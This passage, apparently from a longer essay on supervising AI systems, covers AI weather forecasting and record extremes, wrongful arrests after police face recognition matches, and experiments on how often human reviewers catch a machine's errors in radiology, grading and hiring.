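The Arctic remained a weak spot. Clare and colleagues describe the remaining loss there as small, but Chantry and colleagues report temperature errors as much as 30% larger than those of the old AIFS with the old analysis. Part of this increase may come from the evaluation method, since Chantry and colleagues compared each version with its own analysis, and the losses were less evident against actual observations. The likely cause is still a lack of data, because the five months ran from mid-May to September,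 plus December, and contained little winter sea ice.

This episode is good evidence for system-level monitoring. A forecaster checking one day's map would have struggled to trace a temperature error to a change in the treatment of sea ice. ECMWF's staff found the problem because they tested the whole system before the switch, and they had the data and expertise to repair most of it. A small weather service that downloads an AI model may not have that data or expertise.

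### Forecasting directly from observations

Researchers are trying to remove the physical model from both the training data and the analysis that starts a forecast. One early system, Aardvark, forecasts from observations without an analysis, but its developers still used ERA5 as the training target. According to ECMWF, Aardvark's upper-atmosphere forecasts were about a day behind those of ECMWF's physical model, so its four-day forecast was about as good as the physical model's five-day forecast.

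ECMWF's AI Direct Observation Prediction (AI-DOP) project goes further and learns only from observations. In mid-2025, ECMWF (2025) reported that AI-DOP's upper-air forecasts were still one to two days behind those of established systems, although some of its surface forecasts were comparable. ECMWF reports that in later tests for June 2022, it matched the physical model in the upper air, but only for forecasts 12 hours ahead.

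By November 2026 the project was producing daily forecasts in real time. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a prototype that reads the latest 30 hours of observations in six-hour blocks and can produce a forecast within minutes of new data arriving. The prototype isn't yet part of ECMWF's regular service, and AIFS still starts from the physical model's analysis.

Even if AI-DOP succeeds, it will still need curated data. Its developers can no longer rely on carefully prepared historical files, so the system has to handle late, missing and faulty measurements, and satellites that enter and leave service. It collects and prepares observations with the same software as the physical model, and its developers have also borrowed quality-control tools from the older system.

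### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Forecasts matter most in dangerous weather, but such weather is rare, so the training data contain few examples of it. Sun and colleagues tested what happens when the training data contain none. They used ERA5 data for 1979–2015 and FourCastNet, an early AI weather model that required little enough computing power to train many times.

The researchers removed from the training data every moment at which air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centres, so this cut-off removed roughly the storms of Categories 3 to 5, the top of the hurricane scale. In total, it removed a quarter of the data. To check whether having less data was itself a problem, they trained another version without a random quarter of the data but with all the strong storms left in. They tested both versions,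 and one trained on the full data, on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018–2023.

Hurricane Lee in 2023 is a typical case. Almost all of the 255 forecasts from the versions trained on full or randomly reduced data predicted that Lee's pressure would fall below 970 hectopascals, the study's threshold for Category 5, though about a day late. Every forecast from the version trained without strong storms showed Lee weakening at first, and none showed its pressure falling below 980 hectopascals within five days. That version predicted a moderate Category 3 storm, and nothing in its output indicated an error.

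Ordinary tests would have missed this failure, because the version trained without strong storms did about as well as the others on global weather, weak cyclones and even the paths of strong cyclones. This supports two premises of the argument for supervision, that developers test a narrow system on data like its training data and that the system often can't detect when a case falls outside that data.

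Training data from other regions could, however, improve the model's forecasts. Sun and colleagues trained one version without strong storms from the western Pacific and another without those from the North Atlantic. Each could still forecast severe storms in the ocean whose strong storms had been left out, and many of the storms it predicted had pressures well below 970 hectopascals. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific cyclones, the forecasts were about as good as those of the full version. Low-pressure storms outside the tropics did not help in the same way, probably because different physical processes drive them. The model can thus forecast an event that is new to a region if its training data include physically similar events from elsewhere.

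Newer models are much better at forecasting cyclones. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared ensembles on storms from 2025. Google's FGN forecast storm locations better than ECMWF's physical ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare. But FGN and GenCast, another Google model, both showed a familiar tendency to underestimate the strongest winds, while the physical model stayed within 10% of the reference value.

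Faulty labels may be part of the reason. ERA5 itself understates the strongest cyclone winds, and the wind speeds in both AI models' storms stayed close to ERA5's even after further training on better data. ERA5's successor, ERA6, may eventually help, but its first data are due only towards the end of 2027 (ECMWF, *ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, 2026). The 2025 results do not contradict Sun's finding, because strong cyclones had not been removed from these models' training data.

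### Record heat and a dispute over fair tests

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) looked for unprecedented weather without altering the training data. For each land grid point and calendar month, they took the highest and lowest values in ERA5 for 1979–2017 and collected every case in 2020 that went beyond them. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although one heatwave can account for thousands of these.

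Zhang and colleagues found that most of the AI models they tested beat ECMWF's single high-resolution physical forecast in everyday weather, but the physical forecast was better for record-breaking events at almost every lead time. The AI models forecast too few records, and they underestimated an event more the further it exceeded the old record. The researchers compare this to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. A physical model has no such cap, because its equations still apply at temperatures nobody has measured in that place before.

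Six months later, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) objected in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that the AI models in that test had learned to predict an average, as in the example of the town and the cold front, while the physical forecast was one possible course of the weather. An average will nearly always look too mild on a record day. They showed that the average of the physical ensemble also did much worse on records than the single physical run, although both come from the same forecasting system.

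They therefore compared ensembles with ensembles, using forecasts of heat over land in 2022. Their main measure was the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the record was broken and 0 if it was not. Lower scores are better. A 30% forecast of a record that is then broken scores (1 − 0.3)², or 0.49.

| Ensemble | Brier score for records, three days ahead | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
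|---|---|---|
| Physical model | baseline | 39–45% |
| Physical model with statistical correction | 14% better | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen (a version of GenCast) | 21% better | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 (based on FGN) | 24% better | 9–17% |

The statistical correction correctly predicted as many records as the AI models did, but partly because it predicted too many overall. WeatherNext 2 predicted almost exactly the right number of records. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was higher than in any of the physical model's forecasts from 12 and 36 hours before, while the AI ensembles assigned meaningful probability to temperatures near the one that occurred.

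The reply makes a convincing practical case that a weather service choosing between these ensembles for heat forecasts should prefer the AI ones, but it doesn't fully refute the earlier result. Zhang and colleagues had also tried raising and lowering the forecasts by set amounts, which should offset much of the mildness that comes from averaging, and the physical model still balanced missed records against false alarms better than the AI model GraphCast did. Wessel and colleagues did not test cold or wind, and they say that AI models may still have trouble extrapolating. Zhang and his colleague Engelke are now testing probabilistic models and suspect similar limits, according to Physics World (2026).

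The two teams also ran into a problem familiar from sepsis, where experts can disagree about which cases are real. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in ECMWF's operational analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The AI models they tested had received their final training on the operational analysis, and they did clearly better than the physical model when scored against it. Against ERA5 the results were mixed, and the physical model had the better Brier score for records three days ahead.

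To break the tie, the team used thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 again outperformed the physical ensemble, by 10% three days ahead and 19% at three and a half days. But 50–52% of the stations' records were hotter than anything in the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physical one. The AI figure is much worse than the 9–21% in the table, and closer to what people at a particular place would experience.

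### What forecasters still do

Forecasters at national weather services compare the models, judge how far to trust each one and decide whether to warn the public. They cannot review every number in a global forecast, so they focus their case-by-case review on weather that might do harm. Other staff look after the data. Snell (2026), in *Behind every forecast*, describes how ECMWF monitors millions of observations and looks for anomalies before they spoil a forecast.

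Comparing models helps only if they make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found that the AI models tended to go wrong on the same records, perhaps because they were all trained on ERA5. Agreement among three AI models is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, and a physical model provides a more independent check. It also makes sense for a forecaster to rely on AI for a cyclone's path and give the physical model more weight for the cyclone's winds. Zhang and colleagues want weather services to keep paying for both kinds of model, which seems right while AIFS still needs the physical model to start a forecast.

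Deciding when to issue a warning also requires a judgement about harm. Suppose a missed heatwave is five times as bad as a false warning. If the chance of a heatwave is p, the expected harm is 5p from staying silent and 1 − p from warning, so the service should warn whenever p is above one in six, or about 17%. Someone has to choose that five-to-one ratio, and the rule also requires probabilities that match how often heatwaves occur. In the 2022 test, heat records occurred 48% more often than the uncorrected physical ensemble had predicted, so a service that applied the rule to the ensemble's raw output would have warned too rarely.

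It is less clear how much accuracy forecasters add. Zhang, Wessel and Chalumeau and their colleagues graded the models' output, not the forecasts and warnings that weather services issued. Wessel and colleagues acknowledge this gap and call for tests of the whole forecasting process, including the meteorologists' judgement. Such tests could find that forecasters improve accuracy or reduce it. A forecaster who knows that AI models understate cyclone winds can correct for it, but one who distrusts a sound forecast of record heat can make it worse.

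## Police face recognition: poor images and wrongful arrests

A police officer checking a face recognition result can often compare it only with the picture the software used for the search, whereas forecasters can check an AI model against a physical model that makes different mistakes. In at least 15 publicly known cases, American police have arrested the wrong person after a false match, even though people made every decision to arrest.

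### From a photo to a list of candidates

A search starts with a probe image, a photo of an unknown person that is often a frame from a security camera. The software finds the face, and a neural network turns it into a list of numbers called a template. Developers train the network so that photos of the same person produce more similar templates than photos of different people. The software scores the similarity between the probe's template and that of every photo in a database, such as a collection of mugshots or driver's licence photos, then ranks the people in the database by score.

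The length of the resulting list depends on a setting that the police control, as Grother explains in *Face Recognition* (2026). Grother works on face recognition tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). If the police set a cut-off, the software returns only people who score above it, and sometimes nobody does. Without a cut-off, it returns a fixed number of people, such as the top eight, however low their scores are.

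Searching without a cut-off makes sense for investigators, because a poor photo of the right person may get a low score. But if the culprit isn't in the database, everyone on the list is innocent. Grother puts the software's false alarm rate in that situation at 100%. The officer reading the list then has to reject every name, usually without knowing whether the culprit is in the database.

### False matches in a large database

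Even a strict cut-off produces false matches if the database is large enough. Suppose the software wrongly matches one in every million pairs of different people, and the police search 49 million photos. The expected number of false candidates is:

49,000,000 × (1 ÷ 1,000,000) = 49

If the culprit is also in the database and scores above the cut-off, one candidate in 50 is the right person, a positive predictive value of 2%. When the probe image is good, the list is more useful than this figure suggests because the culprit will usually be at the top, but if the culprit is not in the database, the top candidate is an innocent person.

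More generally, if f is the false match rate and N is the number of photos, a search for someone who isn't in the database produces at least one false candidate with this probability:

1 − (1 − f)^N

With 49 million photos, a false candidate is practically certain. With 250,000 photos, roughly the size of the mugshot database used by St. Louis police, the same software would produce a false candidate in about 22% of such searches. The police can raise the cut-off as the database grows. If it allowed only one false match per billion comparisons, a search of 49 million photos would produce just 0.05 false candidates on average, but the software would also miss more culprits. The formula doesn't fit every product. Grother notes that some algorithms keep the rate of false alarms roughly constant as the database grows.

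The innocent people on the list are there because the software picked them out of millions for their resemblance to the face in the probe image. This undermines the photo lineup, a traditional way to test a suspicion, in which a witness chooses from photos of the suspect and other people. In a fair lineup of six, a witness who remembers nothing will pick an innocent suspect about one time in six. But if software chose that suspect for their resemblance to the culprit, a witness with a good memory may pick them far more often. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies mistaken identifications, told The Washington Post for *Arrested by AI* (2025) that police may in effect "trick" a witness this way, whether they realise it or not.

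The witness then seems to confirm the match, but both the witness and the software have responded to the same resemblance. Yu and Wessler's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* reports that such lineups contributed to at least seven wrongful arrests. They wrote the article for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which has represented several of the people arrested.

### What the software can do with good and poor images

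Face recognition has become extremely accurate under test conditions. Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark* reports on a NIST test that used low-quality webcam pictures to search 1.6 million good mugshots. The product in 11th place ranked the right person first in 99.93% of searches. Grother placed a 2004 portrait of himself among photos of 12 million other people and searched for it with ten algorithms. They found it using pictures of him taken up to 17 years later, even one in full profile.

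The 99.93% figure covers only searches for people who were in the database, so it doesn't show how the software performs when the culprit isn't in it. A webcam picture is also usually much better than a frame from a camera high on a shop wall. Katie Kinsey of the Policing Project at New York University told The Washington Post that nobody had independently tested the technology the way police typically use it, with poor surveillance images and an officer choosing from a list.

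A poor image can make the software miss the culprit, and it can also raise the score of the wrong person. Grother shows a comparison in which an image of only 32 by 24 pixels received a high similarity score against a photo of somebody else. Both false matches and misses also became more common as the face turned away from the camera. He describes a range of conditions, including lighting, sharpness and head position, in which face recognition should work, and advises users not to run the software on images outside that range. This is another example of distribution shift, because a network that learned from recognisable faces still computes a template for an unrecognisable image, and that template may happen to resemble someone's.

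Older evidence suggests that some police forces did the opposite of what Grother advises. *Garbage In, Garbage Out*, a 2019 report by Clare Garvie for Georgetown University's law school, describes a New York case in which a blurred picture of a man suspected of stealing beer produced no useful match. Detectives thought he resembled the actor Woody Harrelson, so they searched with a photo of Harrelson instead and arrested someone from the results. Garvie also found that police had edited the images they searched with, for example by pasting a closed mouth over an open one, which meant the software searched for a face that was partly someone else's. NIST (2019) warned that for at least 5% of images, the software often ranked the right person first but with a score too weak to distinguish true matches from false ones. It concluded that people would have to decide those cases.

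The case of Christopher Gatlin shows how little evidence police may have when they identify a suspect. After two men beat a security guard on a train platform near St. Louis in 2020, a detective ran a face recognition search on a frame from a bus camera. A hood and a surgical mask covered part of the attacker's face. According to the software's manual, an image must be of high quality to produce accurate candidates, but the software still returned several names, including Gatlin's. The guard had a brain injury and remembered almost nothing. He first leaned towards another man's photo, then chose Gatlin's after an officer prompted him to keep thinking. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on release, before a judge threw out the identification and prosecutors dropped the charges. The detective told Gatlin's lawyer in court that he did not think this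 was a reliable way to identify a suspect.

### Differences between demographic groups

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false matches happen mainly because two people's faces are similar, and occur even in pristine pictures. An algorithm can make more of these errors for some groups than for others, possibly because its training data contained too few faces from those groups. Misses depend much more on picture quality. For example, poor lighting can hide the features of a dark-skinned face.

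In 2019, NIST found that false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. Many algorithms had the highest rates for African and East Asian people and the lowest for Eastern Europeans, although some algorithms developed in China reversed the pattern. These figures are now dated, and they didn't apply to every product even then. Price (2019) reports in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* that the algorithms that treated groups most equally in database searches were also among the most accurate.

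Some newer algorithms still produce far more false matches for some groups than for others. At one fixed cut-off, a 2023 algorithm in Grother's 2026 presentation wrongly matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65. Other developers have done better. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a large supplier, reports that NIST's latest results put its algorithm in the top tier for fairness in false matches. Because algorithms differ this much, a police force has to know which one it is buying.

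It also has to know who is in its database. Grother works through an example in which members of two groups match only people from their own group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People in the database | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| False match rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| False matches per search | 0.2 | 0.008 |
| False matches in 1,000 searches | 200 | 8 |

The algorithm's false match rate is 100 times as high for group A, but searches for its members produce only 25 times as many false matches because the database contains fewer of them than of the other group. If the two groups' numbers in the database were swapped, searches for group A would produce 400 times as many. The number of false matches therefore depends on arrest records as well as the algorithm. A group that police arrest more often has more photos in a mugshot database, so its innocent members are more likely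 to be falsely matched.

Seven of the eight wrongly arrested people whom The Washington Post identified were Black. This is consistent with the test results, but it can't be used to measure the software's bias, because nobody knows how many searches the police ran for suspects of each race. Officers' decisions about whom to search for and whom to arrest may also have contributed to the disparity.

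### The arrest of Robert Williams

In 2018, a man stole watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. Metro Times reports that the police had two blurry surveillance photos. Jennifer Coulson, an image examiner for the state of Michigan, ran the suspect's image through face recognition software, which returned hundreds of possible matches. Robert Williams was among them because the database held his driver's licence photo (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*).

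Coulson, a trained examiner, was the first person who could have stopped the error, but she chose Williams. Asked about the choice in a 2023 deposition, she said, "I loved his facial hair growth pattern, the thickness of his lips." Her detailed comparison may have made the choice seem more certain, but it could show only that the two faces looked alike, and the software had already listed Williams for that reason.

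According to a 2020 New York Times report, the police then showed a photo lineup to a security contractor who had watched the store's footage but had not seen the theft in person. She picked Williams. Her choice added almost no new evidence, because she was comparing his photo with the same footage that Coulson had used.

A detective then applied for an arrest warrant. The ACLU later sued on Williams's behalf, alleging that the detective misled the magistrate by leaving out information and that the magistrate issued the warrant without adequate grounds, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. The suit also alleged that Detroit had no policy on face recognition and had not trained its officers in the risks. The police department said that general policies on technology and identification applied at the time and that it later wrote one specific to face recognition, according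 to WXYZ's *Detroit Police Department and ACLU reach agreement*.

In January 2020, officers arrested Williams at home in front of his wife and young daughters. He spent 30 hours in custody. His was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest involving face recognition.

An examiner, a witness, a detective and a magistrate each had a chance to prevent the wrongful arrest. But each relied on the same footage or on somebody else's judgement of it, so their agreement was far weaker evidence than four independent opinions would have been. The EU's rule that two people must verify a biometric match might not have helped, since at least two people endorsed this one. An alibi, a phone record or a fingerprint would have been a better check because it doesn't depend on what anyone's face looks like.

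Detroit settled the case in June 2024. It paid Williams $300,000 and accepted these terms, which ACLU of Michigan and Yu and Wessler describe:

- Officers may not request an arrest warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a photo lineup.
- They may not hold a lineup based solely on a face recognition lead. They first need independent and reliable evidence that links the suspect to the crime.
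- Officers receive training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour.
- The department audits every case since 2017 in which it used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.
- The court can enforce the agreement for four years.

The lineup rule directly addresses the problem of lookalikes by making officers look for other evidence before a witness sees the face. It also means that some real thieves will go free because the police have a good match and nothing else. Detroit has in effect decided that this is better than arresting more people like Williams.

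### Arrests without independent evidence

Many police forces have told officers that a match is only a lead, but officers often treat it as more than that. The Washington Post identified 75 departments that use face recognition, and 40 of them shared records of arrests it had led to. Records from 23 departments were detailed enough to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Fifteen of these, in 12 states, had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In most cases this broke the department's own rules. One police report described an unconfirmed result as a "100% match".

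This is a count of departments, so it doesn't show what share of arrests lacked other evidence. The 23 departments also aren't a random sample, because they were the ones that kept good records and released them. Still, nearly two-thirds had made such an arrest at least once, which is hard to blame on a few careless detectives. Automation bias is one likely explanation. In New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks in 2019 even though DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to another man.

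In one of the eight wrongful arrests that the Post reported, the face match was correct. Miami police were looking for a man who had cashed a fraudulent $36,000 cheque, and face recognition identified Jason Vernau as the man in a bank's video. But a bank investigator had sent the police the wrong clip, which showed Vernau cashing a legitimate cheque for $1,500. More accurate software could not have prevented the arrest, because the error was in the input data. Nobody compared the time on the video with the time of the fraud.

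Yu and Wessler list 14 wrongful arrests that followed false matches. Three took place in 2025:

- New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April. He was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect.
- US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee in July, on a warrant that police in Fargo, North Dakota, had obtained over bank thefts there.
- Police in Orlando, Florida, arrested Beau Burgess in August.

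Lipps spent six months in detention and sued for $10 million in September 2026. In her complaint, she says the police treated the match as sufficient grounds for arrest without confirming it (McConvey, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, 2026). The police deny wrongdoing (CaraComp, *Facial Recognition False Arrest*, 2026).

A 15th case became prominent in November 2026, when a federal judge in Kentucky allowed Alain Vizcay Osorio to sue a detective in Florence. Police had arrested Osorio in 2024 for cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. The judge ruled that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

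None of these 15 arrests took place in 2026, but such cases can take years to come to light. Kimberlee Williams, the most recent addition to the ACLU's list, was arrested in June 2021 and spent six months in jail. When the Post investigated, only seven states had laws explicitly requiring the authorities to disclose their use of face recognition, so some people may never learn why the police suspected them.

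### The police case, and whether stricter rules work

Police credit face recognition with helping to solve many difficult cases. The best-known example is the investigation of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, which had led to more than 1,200 convictions by January 2025. Face recognition was only one of the tools used, so not all of these convictions can be attributed to it. Federal investigators backed up their identifications with phone location data and social media posts, which is how police should apply the rule that a match is only a lead.

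Fifteen wrongful arrests may also be few compared with the number of searches. Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear* describes an earlier Post investigation that obtained records of more than 1,000 criminal investigations using the technology, from only some of the departments that have it. Without reliable totals for searches, correct arrests and wrongful arrests, neither the police nor their critics can calculate an error rate. The police figures also don't show how many crimes would have gone unsolved without the software.

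Witnesses also misidentify people, and their mistakes contributed to the wrongful convictions behind 986 American exonerations between 1989 and the Post's investigation, more than a quarter of the total. Grother judges the software far better than people at comparing unfamiliar faces, especially when the people are tired, untrained or short of time. This is a good reason to use the software to find suspects, but also a reason not to rely on an officer to confirm a match by eye, because the officer is a weaker judge of the same evidence.

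People can sometimes rule out a suspect better than the software can, for example by noticing a small feature that appears in only one picture. But Detroit police missed much larger differences when they arrested Michael Oliver, whose arms were covered in tattoos, and Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant. The perpetrators' appearance should have ruled out both.

Detroit offers some weak evidence that stricter rules help. In August 2023, while the Williams lawsuit was pending, its police chief announced that officers would need other evidence that a suspect had the "means, ability and opportunity" to commit the crime, as ABC News reports in *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. The ACLU's list contains three Detroit arrests before the announcement, in 2019, 2020 and 2023, and none after it. But three arrests in four years are too few to establish a trend, and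 later cases may not have become public yet. Officers may also be running fewer searches, in which case the rules could have reduced correct arrests as well as wrongful ones.

Simply telling officers to treat a match as only a lead seems to achieve much less. St. Louis had such a policy when police arrested Gatlin, and so did Florence, according to Osorio's complaint. Detroit's rules, which a court can enforce, are more specific about what officers must find before they can hold a lineup or ask for a warrant. Indiana has since put a similar protection into state law, and more than 20 cities and other jurisdictions have banned police from using face recognition.

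## Experiments on human reviewers: how often people catch a machine's errors

A false match leads to a wrongful arrest only if officers accept it, so the known cases can't show how often officers reject false matches. Experiments can measure this because the researchers know which of the machine's answers are wrong. They can count the errors people catch and the correct answers people change to wrong ones.

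### When a check reduces errors

Suppose a machine answers yes-or-no questions. Whether case-by-case review of all its answers reduces errors depends on three numbers:

- **e** is the share of the machine's answers that are wrong.
- **h** is the share of those wrong answers that the reviewer catches.
- **f** is the share of correct answers that the reviewer wrongly overturns.

Overturning a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question always produces the right one. As a share of all cases, the review therefore removes e × h errors and adds (1 − e) × f new ones. It helps only if:

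e × h > (1 − e) × f

If a machine is wrong in 5% of 1,000 cases, it makes 50 errors. A reviewer who catches half of them leaves 25. But if the reviewer also wrongly overturns 5% of the 950 correct answers, that adds about 48 errors, and the total rises from 50 to about 73.

The arithmetic is the same as for the screening test, with the machine's errors as the disease and the reviewer as the test. The condition means that more than half of the reviewer's overrides must be right, but in the example only about a third are.

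The bar rises as the machine improves:

| Machine's error rate | h must be more than this many times f | If h is 50%, f must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 12.5% |
| 5% | 19 | 2.6% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.05% |

When a hospital installs better software, a human check that used to remove errors may thus start adding them, even if the staff work exactly as before. The staff may also get worse at catching errors, because a more accurate machine makes them less often. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on supervising AI output where errors have serious consequences, points out that human inspectors are especially prone to miss rare targets.

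Counting errors treats them all as equally bad, which they seldom are. If a missed error does k times as much harm as a wrong override, review reduces total harm when k × e × h is greater than (1 − e) × f. In the example, this happens once k passes 1.9. If k is 5, the machine alone does 250 units of harm and the reviewed machine does about 173. A reviewer can therefore increase the number of errors while reducing the harm they do. Somebody has to choose k, as with the heatwave warnings.

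### Signal detection theory

Psychologists analyse tasks like this with signal detection theory, which describes how well an observer picks out a signal from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker, in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose it as a model of oversight, with the machine's errors as the signal. They add that the overseer must be able to act on an error as well as detect it.

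The theory separates a reviewer's ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, called d′ ("d-prime"), from the amount of evidence the reviewer demands before overturning an output, called the criterion or c:

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

c = −½ × [z(h) + z(f)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is about −1.64. The reviewer in the example has a d′ of 1.64 and a c of 0.82. A reviewer who was guessing would have a d′ of 0. A reviewer with a higher c is more reluctant to overturn the machine.

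*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the formula for the best threshold. If only mistakes carry a cost, the reviewer should overturn an output when the evidence is at least β times as likely to appear with a wrong output as with a right one:

β = [(1 − e) ÷ e] × (cost of a wrong override ÷ cost of a missed error)

If a missed error and a wrong override are equally bad, β is 19 in the example. Assuming the theory's usual bell curves, a reviewer of the same ability who used this threshold would catch only about 17% of the errors but spoil only about 0.5% of the correct answers. The total would fall from 50 errors to about 46, which is a small improvement for reading 1,000 cases but still better than 73. If a missed error is five times as bad as a wrong override, β falls to 3.8, and the best threshold is almost exactly the one the reviewer was already using.

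Telling reviewers to be more sceptical therefore has a limited effect. Scepticism lowers their threshold for rejecting the machine's answer, so they catch more errors but also reject more correct answers. To get better at telling the two apart (a higher d′), reviewers need more skill or better evidence, such as an alibi or phone record that a police officer could check against a face match.

Deferring to the machine is not always a mistake. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) shows that a person advised by a machine does best with two thresholds, one for cases the machine has flagged and a stricter one for cases it has not. For example, a radiologist should need less additional evidence to diagnose cancer where good software has marked it. Deference is automation bias only when the other evidence should have outweighed the machine's answer.

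### Wrong suggestions about X-rays and scans

The classic experiment on automation bias in radiology is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast X-ray looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in diagnosis, reports how often the radiologists chose the correct grade:

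| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Anyone who accepted all 40 suggestions without checking them would have made 12 errors. At the rates in the table, a very experienced radiologist would make between 11 and 12, and an inexperienced one about 15. The comparison is a little unfair, because BI-RADS has several grades and some disagreements may have been minor. The result is still poor, since a machine that is wrong 30% of the time should be easy to improve on.

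The experiment doesn't show how often radiologists follow bad advice at work. It used no AI system, no patient depended on the answers, and Sánchez notes that the error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use. The radiologists also never graded the mammograms without suggestions, which the researchers acknowledged as a limitation, according to the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging. Some of the gap between the two columns could therefore come from differences between the mammograms.

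In a later experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists searched 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, both with and without a real AI product. In half the scans, the software had marked at least one harmless spot. Inexperienced radiologists were certain that 63% of these spots were harmless when they read alone, but only 23% when they saw the marks. For very experienced radiologists, the figure was 63% both times.

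That is more encouraging than the mammogram result, but there were only three readers at each level. The software also helped the inexperienced readers, who found 69% of the aneurysms without it and all of them with it. Their specificity dropped from 81% to 66%, but the study was so small that this change was not statistically significant.

A machine can also mislead by marking nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers looked at cancers that the AI had missed. Their median sensitivity was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI's prompts. This study was small too, and the researchers deliberately filled the test set with AI errors.

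People may be misled by human experts about as easily as by machines. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, physicians received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount.

### Teachers and a harsh grade

Among teachers, though, the label made a difference in one direction. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) sent 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise already marked 5 out of 10, with a list showing which of the pupil's five answers were correct. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the mark was too harsh and should have been 8. For the others, only one was correct, so the mark was too generous and should have been 2. The researchers told half the teachers that a colleague had given the mark, and half that an AI system had.

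If nobody had changed the mark, its average distance from the fair one would have been 3 points. Teachers who saw the harsh mark reduced that distance to about 1.4 points when they thought a colleague had given the mark, but only to about 1.6 when they thought an AI had. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the remaining distance was 0.3 points, or 22%, larger with the AI label. For the generous mark, the label made no significant difference.

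These figures measure how far the final marks were from the fair ones, not how many teachers noticed the error. The effect is also modest, less than a third of a point. Still, any effect is striking, because the teachers could work out the fair mark by counting the correct answers on a list. Real grading is harder, and Goulas and colleagues say that ambiguity and fatigue could make teachers follow the AI either more or less closely.

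Their explanation is less convincing than their main result. They attribute much of the effect to the teachers' belief that the AI was competent, but asked the teachers about its competence only after they had graded. They also report that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both situations, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

### Hiring advice with a racial bias

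Bias, unlike a marking error, may not be visible in an individual case. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, a study from the University of Washington and Indiana University, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people online to pick three of five job applicants for interview. Four applicants were qualified and had work histories of similar quality, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. Two of the qualified applicants were White and two belonged to one other racial group. Anyone who did not pick the fifth applicant had to take two from one group and one from the other, and the researchers recorded which group got the majority.

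Participants favoured White and non-White applicants about equally often when they had no advice or balanced advice. When a simulated AI recommended only the White applicants for a high-status job, 90% of selections had a White majority, compared with 9% when it recommended only the non-White applicants. Participants also closely followed milder bias. When one version of the AI favoured White applicants for high-status jobs about 74% of the time, participants did so 75% of the time.

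The participants were not professional recruiters, and they had four minutes for each set of applicants. They also had little reason to reject a recommendation when four applicants were equally qualified, since it helped them choose and no choice would have been wrong. A recruiter who can see real differences between applicants might follow the advice less.

h has no clear meaning here because no single selection contained an error to catch. The researchers could see the discrimination only by comparing selections across many participants, which is a task for system-level monitoring. An employer who relied on a person to approve each shortlist could pass on the AI's bias uncorrected.

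Wilson and colleagues also had some participants first take a test of unconscious associations between race and status, similar to those in workplace bias training. These participants made selections that went against racial stereotypes about 13% more often. However, none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant, so the result is only a lead for further research.

### People and AI together, across hundreds of experiments

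In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (g = −0.23).

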